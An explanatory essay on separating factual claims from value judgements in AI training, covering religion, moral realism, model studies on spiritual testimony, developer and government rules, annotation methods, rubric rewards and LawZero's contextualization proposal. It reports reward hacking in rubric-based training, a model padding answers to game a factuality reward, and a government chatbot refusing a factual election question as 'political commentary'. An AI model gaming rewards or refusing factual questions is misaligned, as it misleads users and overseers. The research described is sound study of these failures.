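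Not every political disagreement is reasonable in this sense. Rawls recognised that people also disagree out of prejudice, self-interest or ignorance, and the partisan errors in the surveys of fact and opinion seem to come more from party loyalty than from careful weighing. A developer shouldn't assume that both sides have a case just because an argument is heated. Who won an election, what a bill contains, what a candidate said and what last month's unemployment rate was are questions of fact, even when people are angry about them.

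### Religion

Believers and atheists mostly agree that "God created the universe" is either true or false. A. J. Ayer disagreed, arguing in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that talk of a transcendent God is meaningless because no possible experience bears on it, and that the atheist's denial is meaningless too. A common reply is that no possible experience bears on Ayer's own test for meaning either. If religious claims do mean something, most of them are not matters of taste, since someone who says, for example, that Jesus rose from the dead is describing an event.

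Believers and outsiders share no method for settling religious claims. Some believers appeal to scripture or revelation, which an outsider has no reason to accept as evidence, and many outsiders demand a kind of evidence that believers think inappropriate to God. Testing a version of the claim doesn't always settle the disagreement. In 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues reported a trial in which Christian groups prayed for patients having heart surgery. Among patients who didn't know whether anyone was praying for them, 52% of those who were prayed for had complications, compared with 51% of those who were not. A believer can accept this result and reply that God has no obligation to take part in an experiment. The trial is evidence against the factual claim that prayer by strangers reduces surgical complications, but the claim that God answers prayer, once qualified in this way, is nearly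 untestable.

The claim that there is life after death is unusual because it could be confirmed but never disproved. The philosopher John Hick pointed out that if people survive death, they may find out that they have, but if they don't, nobody will be there to notice.

Freedom of conscience gives a separate reason for restraint. John Locke argued in 1689 that saving souls is not the government's job, partly because force can change what people profess but not what they believe. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects everyone's freedom to hold a religion and to change it. These principles limit states, and a company violates nobody's rights when its chatbot argues about God. But a single system that presses the same answer on hundreds of millions of people could influence belief more than any preacher, so it seems sensible for developers to apply these principles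 too. Doing so restrains how a system behaves without turning religious claims into preferences.

Religion also involves ordinary facts. Scholars have used handwriting and radiocarbon tests to date the Great Isaiah Scroll, from the Dead Sea caves, to roughly the second century BC. Historians can establish what the Council of Nicaea decided in 325. The statement that Muslims regard the Quran as the word of God is an attributed claim, and it is also a fact. People sometimes fail to recognize a claim as factual because of its religious associations, as may have happened with the statement about the Earth's age in Mettler and Mondak's survey.

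### Objections from moral realists and believers

Moral realists object to calling "slavery is unjust" subjective, because they think it is simply true. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The philosophers were almost evenly divided on whether aesthetic value is objective.

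Realists can point out that disagreement proves little, since people once disagreed bitterly about the age of the Earth even though it had a definite age. J. L. Mackie replied in *Ethics* (1977) that scientists disagree because their evidence is thin or their inferences are poor, whereas moral disagreement mostly reflects different ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Realists can answer that moral disagreement can also come from error, since the people who defended slavery tended to profit from it, and self-interest often leads people to false beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism can allow for faultless moral disagreement if "faultless" describes how people formed their beliefs.

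The label "value judgement" implies that observation and proof would not settle a claim, but the claim could still be true. Even this label is slightly partisan, because some realists think moral inquiry tests its claims against experience much as science does. "Subjective" is far more partisan. It implies that no moral claim is true independently of what people think, which most of the surveyed philosophers reject. It also implies that a creed is a kind of preference, which believers and atheists both reject. A model trained on thousands of examples labelled "subjective" might well learn this theory too. "Disputed, with no agreed way to settle it" would be a better label, because realists, relativists, believers and atheists could all accept it.

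### How six language models rate spiritual and scientific testimony

Language models already handle spiritual claims differently from other claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reports three studies testing Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. None of these is now its developer's strongest model. Two of the studies reused experiments previously run on people, so the models' answers can be compared with human ones.

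The first study used deliberately empty statements in New Age language, such as "It is in refining that we are guided." In the original experiment, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of statements like this, which researchers attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. On a seven-point scale, the scientist averaged 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Guan asked each model to rate the same statements both as itself and as one of 301 real participants, whose country and religious views the prompt described. The spiritual leader scored higher than the scientist in ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, and they tied in the other two.

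Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them just as empty ("It is in quantizing that we are constrained"). The spiritual leader's rating fell in all twelve combinations, and the scientist now scored higher in ten. The models apparently rated how well the speaker suited the vocabulary. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the study shows that this reversal happens but not how general it is. Some of the largest gaps are also artefacts of repetition, because Qwen and Llama, answering as themselves, gave the scientist's New Age statements the minimum score every time.

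In the second study, people stated a scientific or religious belief they held and how confident they were in it. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief described how it works as "unknown" or "a mystery". After "a mystery", people's confidence fell by 1.13 points for scientific beliefs and 0.61 for religious ones. Models answering as those same people lowered their scientific confidence by 1.01 to 1.58 points, but their religious confidence changed by only −0.25 to +0.09. The models thus exaggerated a difference that exists in people. When the models answered as themselves, their initial confidence was between 2.10 and 3.38 out of seven for the religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for the scientific ones.

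The third study was new. The prompt described a fictional village where two men forecast the state of the river every week for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. One of them then offered an explanation for some village event, either natural (the summer fever starts in the goat pens) or spiritual (the spirits of the burial ground send it). For each explanation Guan measured

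D = C(strong) − C(weak),

where C is the probability, from 0 to 100, that the model gave the explanation when the forecaster with the stronger or the weaker record endorsed it. A large D means that the record made a large difference.

The test may be flawed because the models gave the spiritual explanations only 0 to 7 points before anyone endorsed them, so an endorser's poor record could barely lower the scores. Guan therefore repeated the test with a prompt that cast the model as a lifelong resident of a village where everyone knows that spirits exist. The spiritual explanations then started between 26 and 63 points.

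| Model | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as resident | Spiritual causes, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In the first version, five models gave weight to the forecaster's record when judging claims about natural causes, but hardly any when judging claims about spiritual ones. Llama barely used the record except for further river forecasts. When the prompt was changed, the gap remained in four models and disappeared in Qwen. When the better forecaster said he was guided by a river spirit rather than a measuring post, all six models also gave his record less weight in judging natural explanations.

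This last pattern is hard to call a bias. A man's skill at predicting a river is some evidence that he understands goat pens, but it is not obviously evidence about ghosts. Sonnet's answers fit this reading, because when it answered as a resident, it let the record count for spiritual causes (a D of 20.8) once the forecaster credited the river spirit. The first study is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a model will judge testimony by its content, because the statements in that study had no content.

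Guan suggests two possible origins. Religious writers treat mystery as a respectable answer while scientific writers treat it as a gap in knowledge, and a model could learn this difference in pretraining. Or developers may have afterwards trained the models to be respectful about faith. Comparing models before and after that later training would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

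### Rules that developers and governments have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's published account of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the default depends on the type of question. For a factual question ("Is the Earth flat?"), the model should rely on good sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For a question of taste, it should chat and respect the user's preferences. For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Users and developers can change these defaults, and a developer may, for example, instruct a model to argue against affirmative action. (Later revisions include the rules for 13- to 17-year-olds in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).)

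The list has no entry for religion. "Does God answer prayer?" is phrased as a factual question, but few people would want a reply based only on clinical trials. OpenAI does give models advice about tone, asking them to provide cultural context and show respect when they describe less mainstream religious traditions.

Sorting whole questions as factual or subjective also overlooks that a single answer can contain both factual claims and value judgements. In OpenAI's sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model says "opponents" suggest that higher taxes could discourage investment. That is a contested factual claim, and a better answer would report what economists have found. Attribution does suit the reply's claim about fairness, which no study could settle.

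OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong. Wikipedia's neutrality policy has no such exception. Its editors may not write that genocide is evil in the encyclopedia's own voice, though they may report who has said so. They also may not present facts as opinions, and they should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The same policy covers art, so an article on Shakespeare should note that he is widely considered one of the greatest authors in English. Both approaches can be defended, because an encyclopedia loses little by leaving readers to condemn genocide themselves, whereas a chatbot that answers a direct question with "views differ" misleads the user about how much support each side has.

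In March 2026 OpenAI said it generally avoids having its models choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But drawing up a list of exceptions already requires some moral judgement.

Anthropic relies less on rules for types of question. *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a central part in training the company's Claude models, favours cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains that "good values" doesn't mean a fixed set of correct ones. In *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the blogger learntechmaury observes that the document mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, beyond a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons. The blogger also quotes its aim that people across the political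 spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Anthropic had used almost the same words in a November 2025 post that also introduced a test of even-handedness. Fortune (2025) noted that the post appeared as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

That campaign had produced an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks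 for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to obtain supplier documents describing each model and its acceptable uses.

The two principles match the distinction between facts and values fairly well, but the example of DEI is a problem. Whether DEI programmes are good is a political question of the kind Rawls had in mind, so a neutrality rule that calls one side's commitments dogma is not neutral on that question. Supporters would answer that the order corrects an existing lean. That is at least partly a factual claim, and researchers can test it by measuring chatbots' political slant.

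China's government openly decides which values a model must express. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. They also call for accurate, reliable output. In February 2024, a national standards committee extended this to training data. Under its technical requirements, developers must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, categories that include political content. The requirements also limit how often a model may refuse acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't comply by refusing every sensitive question.

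Such rules affect facts as well as opinions. OpenAI uses the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 to test its own rule that no topic is off limits. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre and adds that censorship has left many younger people in China unaware of them. One rejected answer gives a pleasant, accurate-sounding account of the square's cultural importance but never mentions the killings.

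### The America.gov chatbot

A government chatbot in the United States soon ran into the same problem. On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, an AI service for finding federal information. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report, describes how the chatbot's answer to a question about widespread voter fraud in 2020 changed within a day. On the first day, it replied that official federal assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. Democratic politicians shared its answers with delight, since Trump maintains that he won. On 30 September it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

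Nobody outside the project knows why the answer changed. The White House said only that it would keep updating the service to provide accurate and reliable information. Developers often adjust new products, and a cautious engineer could have added a filter for election questions without being told to.

Whatever the cause, the second reply misclassifies a factual question. "Widespread" is vague, but the first reply specified fraud large enough to change the result and identified whose assessments it was reporting, so a reader could check it. Calling the same information "political commentary" falsely suggests that the outcome of the 2020 election is a matter of opinion, which favours one side. OpenAI warns its models against this, on the grounds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda.

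The chatbot was also inconsistent. According to The Straits Times, on 30 September the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that the US had its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden, citing the official consumer price index. That claim is as political as the one about fraud, and official records are relevant to both. If the developers had judged individual claims instead of whole topics, the chatbot could have kept reporting the 2020 findings of federal assessments and declined only to say whether Biden deserved to win.

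## Collecting labels for accuracy apart from labels for judgement

To treat factual claims and value judgements differently, a developer needs labelled examples of each, and the labels depend heavily on the question the labellers answer. Suppose a building bans aggressive dogs. People answer "Does this dog look aggressive?" differently from "Does this dog break the rules?", even though the two questions seem equivalent, and a model trained on answers to one makes systematic mistakes when predicting answers to the other.

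### Asking about features and asking about rules

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules, each with three factual features. Any one feature was enough to break the rule.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when labellers judged only features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
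| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or short texts. One group of labellers said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing there was a rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation whenever a labeller had ticked at least one feature. A second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

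Suppose the photograph shows a fairly large, slightly shaggy dog (the numbers here are invented). In the first group of 20 people, nine tick "large", four tick "not well groomed" and one ticks "appears aggressive". Two people tick two features each, so 12 people have ticked at least one, and the violation rate is 60%. In the second group, eight of the 20 say the dog breaks the rule, a rate of 40%. A classifier trained on the first group's labels would give this dog a probability of violation near 0.6, and one trained on the second group's would give it about 0.4. A landlord who banned any dog scoring above 0.5 would ban this one under the first classifier and let it stay under the second.

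Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the answers of people who had read the rule. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where those people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data.

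The researchers suggest that people who know the rule find fewer violations because wrongly finding one could hurt someone, whereas wrongly describing a photograph seems harmless, so they give close cases the benefit of the doubt. Rudner's argument about inductive risk seems to apply to labellers too. Knowing the rule also affected the factual answers, making people less likely to say that a feature was present for 11 of the 12 features. The difference in verdicts remained when the first group was given some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. It also made no difference whether the second group gave its verdict before or after listing the features.

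Most of these features are vague, though. People can reasonably disagree about whether a dog is "large", but they have much less room to disagree about whether a page gives the federal minimum wage as $7.25. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps might be smaller in an ordinary collection of photographs. They counted the second group's answers as correct because they wanted to reproduce human judgement, but a landlord who wanted the rule applied strictly might prefer the first group's.

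Still, a developer can't safely turn factual labels into verdicts with a simple rule. A label recording that a reply "mentions only one party's arguments" doesn't record that the reply is unfair, even if the developer's policy defines unfairness that way. It also seems sensible to collect factual labels from people who don't know what verdict their labels will lead to.

### Recording beliefs or enforcing one rule

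A developer also has to decide what to do when labellers disagree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of dataset. For a descriptive dataset, labellers give their own opinions and the developer keeps the differences. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs this kind. For a prescriptive dataset, labellers apply one view, set out in written guidelines, whatever they personally think. A social media company needs this kind to enforce its content policy. (Balagopalan's team uses "descriptive" in a different sense, for its feature labels.)

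Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and pairs of them agreed 73.9% of the time on average. Twenty others applied detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. The last twenty judged whether posts met "the criteria for hate speech" but received only a short definition, and they agreed 72.5% of the time. They apparently relied mostly on their own opinions, but a developer who wrote instructions like these would probably believe that the labels followed a common standard.

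A descriptive dataset needs dozens or even hundreds of labellers per item to represent a population, and it is hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless click. Its purpose is to preserve disagreement over values, so taking the majority label would defeat it. Prescriptive guidelines are hard to write and never cover every case, and somebody has to choose whose view they contain. But outsiders can at least read the guidelines and object to them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording which guideline each label is based on, since most projects lose that information.

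Suppose a developer wants labels for the statement "The current wage is exploitative". A descriptive dataset might record that 11 of 20 labellers agree, which is a fact about those labellers. The instructions for a prescriptive dataset might define exploitative pay as anything below a published estimate of living costs. Labellers would then agree much more often, but only because whoever wrote the definition had already made the value judgement.

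Neither approach is enough for a factual claim. If 12 of 20 people believe that the federal minimum wage is $9, a descriptive dataset records a popular mistake, and guidelines containing the wrong figure would produce the same mistake with more agreement among labellers. Guidelines can help by telling labellers where to check. A developer can also give more weight to labellers who have been reliable before, but this makes sense only if the question has a right answer.

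### What a single preference hides

The comparisons that usually train a reward model do none of this, so a single choice combines accuracy, tone and politics. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how much such overall judgements depend on accuracy. One group rated the overall quality of 900 replies and product texts, and another checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

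In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the raters. They also checked a sample of about 300 replies themselves. These are the shares of replies with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | According to the raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
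| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive replies, yet the raters reported the fewest there. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many evidently trusted a confident tone. The exact figures are uncertain because each of the researchers' percentages is based on roughly 60 replies or fewer, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The gap for assertive replies is too large for these problems alone to explain.

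Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). A reward model trained on such scores could therefore teach a language model to sound assertive, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences.

### Scoring correctness separately

One remedy is to have annotators rate accuracy separately. For the *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, contractors scored each of about 37,000 replies separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Researchers still use the dataset, though not always for accuracy. *ORBIT* (2026) uses it to test a method for making models more helpful, coherent and concise, but leaves out correctness.

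Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a smaller and more careful set at the chip company NVIDIA, with 21,362 replies and at least three people scoring each. They trained a reward model to predict all five scores, from 0 to 4, and for some of their later training they combined three of them:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Suppose answer A gives the minimum wage correctly but drily, and scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence. Answer B is friendlier but wrongly gives $7.50, and scores 4, 2 and 4. With weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45, A wins with a total of 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95, against 2.6 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 6.0 for B. If labellers had only picked the better answer, they might have chosen B because it was friendlier, and the label would not have recorded the reason. With separate scores, a developer who thinks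 accuracy matters more can raise its weight without asking anyone to label the answers again.

The scores are less independent than this example suggests. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so they share about 89% of their variation. Wang and colleagues explain that nearly all the replies were coherent, so accuracy became the main thing that made one more helpful than another. That is plausible, but raters may also have formed a general impression and let it influence both scores. Hosking's team found evidence of this when they showed raters replies to the wrong question. The raters marked these replies as less factual as well as less relevant, although they were told to judge the two separately.

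Chance-corrected agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 during the project. Clearer instructions helped, but the team also discarded about half of all annotations and dropped replies whose helpfulness scores were too far apart. This filtering removes some honest disagreement along with careless work, which is reasonable when raters are judging facts but risky when they are judging values. The dataset has no score for whether a reply takes sides, so a rater who disliked a reply's politics could express that only through the five scores it does have.

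Even a good correctness score doesn't guarantee a more truthful model. When Wang's team used the combined score in a common form of reinforcement learning, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. They suspected the training had included too few multiple-choice questions. Another method, which trained the model on pairs of replies with different helpfulness scores, raised accuracy to 63.2%.

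### Programs for checkable answers and rubrics for open questions

Much of the research published in 2025 and 2026 divides training tasks by whether a program can check the answer. If a question has a known answer, as in mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with it and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that they work only where there is a verifiable truth to compare with. For open-ended questions, another language model grades the answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

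Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, each written for a particular question in medicine or science. In the simplest version, the reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the items the answer meets) / (sum of all the weights).

A verifiable reward is then a rubric with one item, "matches the known answer". They argue that correctness must outweigh matters such as style, and they weighted essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3.

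A rubric for "Should Congress raise the minimum wage to $15?" might require the answer to state the current rate correctly (1.0), report that the evidence on jobs is mixed (1.0), give a moral argument from each side (0.7) and use plain language (0.3). An answer that got the current rate wrong but met every other item would score 2.0/3.0, or about 0.67. The first two items concern facts, while the third enforces the developer's opinion about how to answer political questions. In Röttger's terms, the rubric is a prescriptive guideline for one question. A developer could label each item as factual or evaluative and report the two subtotals separately.

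Models trained with rubrics did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on a test of medical conversations than models trained on a judge's plain mark out of ten. However, in the version that did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the items, which again makes it hard to see how much of the reward came from accuracy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions outperformed using either alone.

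### Claims that fall between the two

Many factual claims fit neither method well. A program can't check predictions or contested factual claims because they have no known answer. Settled facts are also hard to check when a long answer contains fifty of them, because checking them all is slow and a rubric will mention only a few. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length and found that they made more unsupported claims in long answers than comparable models without that training. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had focused on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy.

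Their own method splits an answer into single claims and has a language model check each one against web search results. Rewarding only the share of supported claims would encourage very short answers, since one true sentence scores 100% and an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 90%. Rewarding detail as well creates another loophole. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version of the model said that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. So Chen and colleagues used a reward with three parts:

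R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of the judge's preference. Averaged over six tests, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, the answers contained 23% more supported claims, and they were no less helpful overall. The last part of the reward is still an overall comparison of two answers, but it has its own weight and can't hide the count of errors. A claim counts as supported if a model finds backing for it in search results, which may be wrong.

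*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a stricter reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency, however many of its other claims are right. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids slow web searches by using a prepared checklist to measure coverage and a separate model to score truthfulness.

Rubrics can make accuracy worse if they mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a fairly reliable grader. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained original. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of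 the rubric weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to being correct or leaving things out. The trained model's answers were longer, met more criteria and contained more false claims.

A cheap grader adds a second problem, because it gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. During training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely discussed the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues also relied on language models for the final judgements, and they did not test whether changing the weights would fix the loss of accuracy. *MetaRubric* (2026) takes a step towards such a change by making support for an answer's content an explicit part of the reward, alongside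 coverage.

Contested factual claims remain the hardest to reward. Rewarding a flat "yes" or "no" on whether a $15 minimum wage would eliminate jobs teaches the model to overstate the evidence. But a program can check whether an answer correctly reports a source's claim, such as the Congressional Budget Office's estimate.

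## Marking training text as established fact or as something someone said

Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose to rewrite each piece of training text as a record that somebody said something, unless it reports a measurement, a proof or the output of a program. They call this contextualization. Most of the training set would then consist of facts such as that the Congressional Budget Office published an estimate of how a $15 minimum wage would affect jobs, which is certain even if the estimate is wrong. The researchers hope to use this data to train the Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of imitating the people who make such statements.

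Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give two reasons for the rewriting. The first is that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. The second is that much of what people write is false. Even when a statement is false, though, it is still true that a particular source made it at a particular time, as when Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

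### From a web page to a probability

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method formally, and an outline follows.

1. Turn the source into statements that are definitely either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other.
2. Give each statement one of two forms. Direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements get "factual syntax". Everything else becomes an attributed claim (LawZero's term is "communication act"), with its source, venue and date.
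3. For every attributed claim "A said X", add "X is true" as a hidden variable, which is a statement whose truth the data don't reveal and the system has to estimate.
4. Train a neural network, the predictor, to assign probabilities that explain the records well. A second model, the explainer, proposes other hidden statements that might help, such as "A was trying to sell something", and the predictor estimates how likely each of them is.

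The ideal that training aims at is

P_n(X) = P_0(X | D_n),

where D_n is the set of n records and P_0 gives the probabilities before anyone looks at them. P_0 favours accounts of the world with short descriptions. Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so the predictor only approximates it.

The explainer helps by breaking up hard questions. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a $15 minimum wage would cost jobs, and the explainer proposes the hidden statement Z, "most low-wage employers face little competition for workers". (Such employers may be paying less than they could afford, so a higher minimum might not lead them to cut jobs.) If the predictor gives Z a probability of 0.4, and gives job losses a probability of 0.3 if Z is true and 0.8 if it is false, the answer is

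0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60.

These numbers are invented, and the real system would average over many such statements. A user could read the statements to see where the answer came from.

Because established facts and people's statements are marked differently throughout training, a user can later choose to ask about the world or about what people would say. For example, a user could ask how likely it is that the minimum wage is $7.25, or how likely a union is to say that the wage is exploitative. Bengio argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that ordinary language models can answer only the second kind of question, because they always give what some person would say.

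Bengio and colleagues list requirements that the rewriting must meet, but they don't provide a program that does the rewriting.

### The four wage sentences again

LawZero's researchers don't discuss wages, but their rules would produce something like this:

| Sentence | Record in the training set | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour | The US Department of Labor stated on its website, on a given date, that the rate is $7.25 | Whether the rate is $7.25 |
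| Raising it to $15 would cost jobs | The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that a rise to $15 by 2025 would reduce employment by 1.4 million | Whether the rise would cost jobs; whether the estimate used sound assumptions |
| It is unjust to pay full-time workers less than they need to live on | A campaigner said this in a speech, on a given date | What a worker needs to live on; what the campaigner believes |
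| The current wage is exploitative | A union wrote this in a leaflet, on a given date | Whether employers deduct the cost of uniforms from pay; why the union chose the word |

The wage rate is the most settled claim of the four, but it is marked as something a government department said because Congress set it at $7.25 by law and nobody measured or proved it. The training set would contain reports of that law. The system should still conclude that the rate is almost certainly $7.25, since court rulings, payslips and newspapers of every political colour are consistent with that figure.

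If LawZero's own engineers ran an economic model and got the estimate of 1.4 million lost jobs, they could add a second record, in factual syntax, stating that the model produces that number from the inputs they used. Whether 1.4 million jobs would really disappear would remain a hidden variable.

### What repetition does

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict text whether or not it is true, so the model would learn to repeat the claim. Each further copy would make the problem worse and harder to correct afterwards.

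With contextualization, each copy of a claim becomes a record of who said it. An example from Bengio and colleagues records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The system then has to explain why so many people say such things. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the best explanation would be that they are a group with shared false beliefs, because a flat Earth conflicts with everything else in the data about the planet.

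A little arithmetic shows how much depends on finding that explanation. Each new post changes the odds that the Earth is flat according to

new odds = old odds × P(post | Earth is flat) / P(post | Earth is round).

If the group's members would post the same thing whatever shape the planet was, the fraction is 1 and even a million posts don't change the odds that the Earth is flat. But if the system treats the posts as independent reports and puts the fraction at 1.1, 100 posts multiply those odds by almost 14,000. So attribution doesn't stop repetition from swaying the system unless it also learns that people copy one another. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that the posts need not lead the model to believe the Earth is flat.

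The contrast with ordinary training is also weaker in practice than in the example. Real text usually comes with some context, and an ordinary model can learn that flat-Earth claims appear on certain forums, much as it learns which news outlets call the minimum wage "unacceptable". But there is no separate way to ask the model whether the flat-Earth claims are true.

### Value judgements

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that their method must assume either that moral claims are true or false, or that they are neither. They reply that recording a moral claim as something a person said requires neither assumption. "Red is the best color" has the grammar of a claim about the world but expresses a preference, so the training set records only that somebody said it. They treat "torture is wrong" the same way, since moral realists and their opponents can agree that a certain person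 said those words. If moral claims do have truth values, they add, the Scientist AI, like human scientists, has no guarantee of reaching the moral truth.

This works well for the records but less well for the hidden variables. The method requires a hidden variable for every claim that somebody asserts, but only statements that are definitely true or false qualify. So someone has to decide whether "torture is wrong" gets one. If it does, the predictor will produce a probability that torture is wrong. No measurement in the data bears on that question, so the probability will depend heavily on P_0 and on what people tend to say. If it doesn't, the system can report that most people condemn torture but can't estimate whether they are right. The second option seems closer to what Bengio and colleagues intend, judging by how they treat colours, though a moral realist might object that it leaves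 out a truth.

"Yoshua prefers red" is a factual claim about a person, but nobody can observe a preference directly, so his preference can only be a hidden variable. What gets recorded as fact is that Yoshua said he prefers red.

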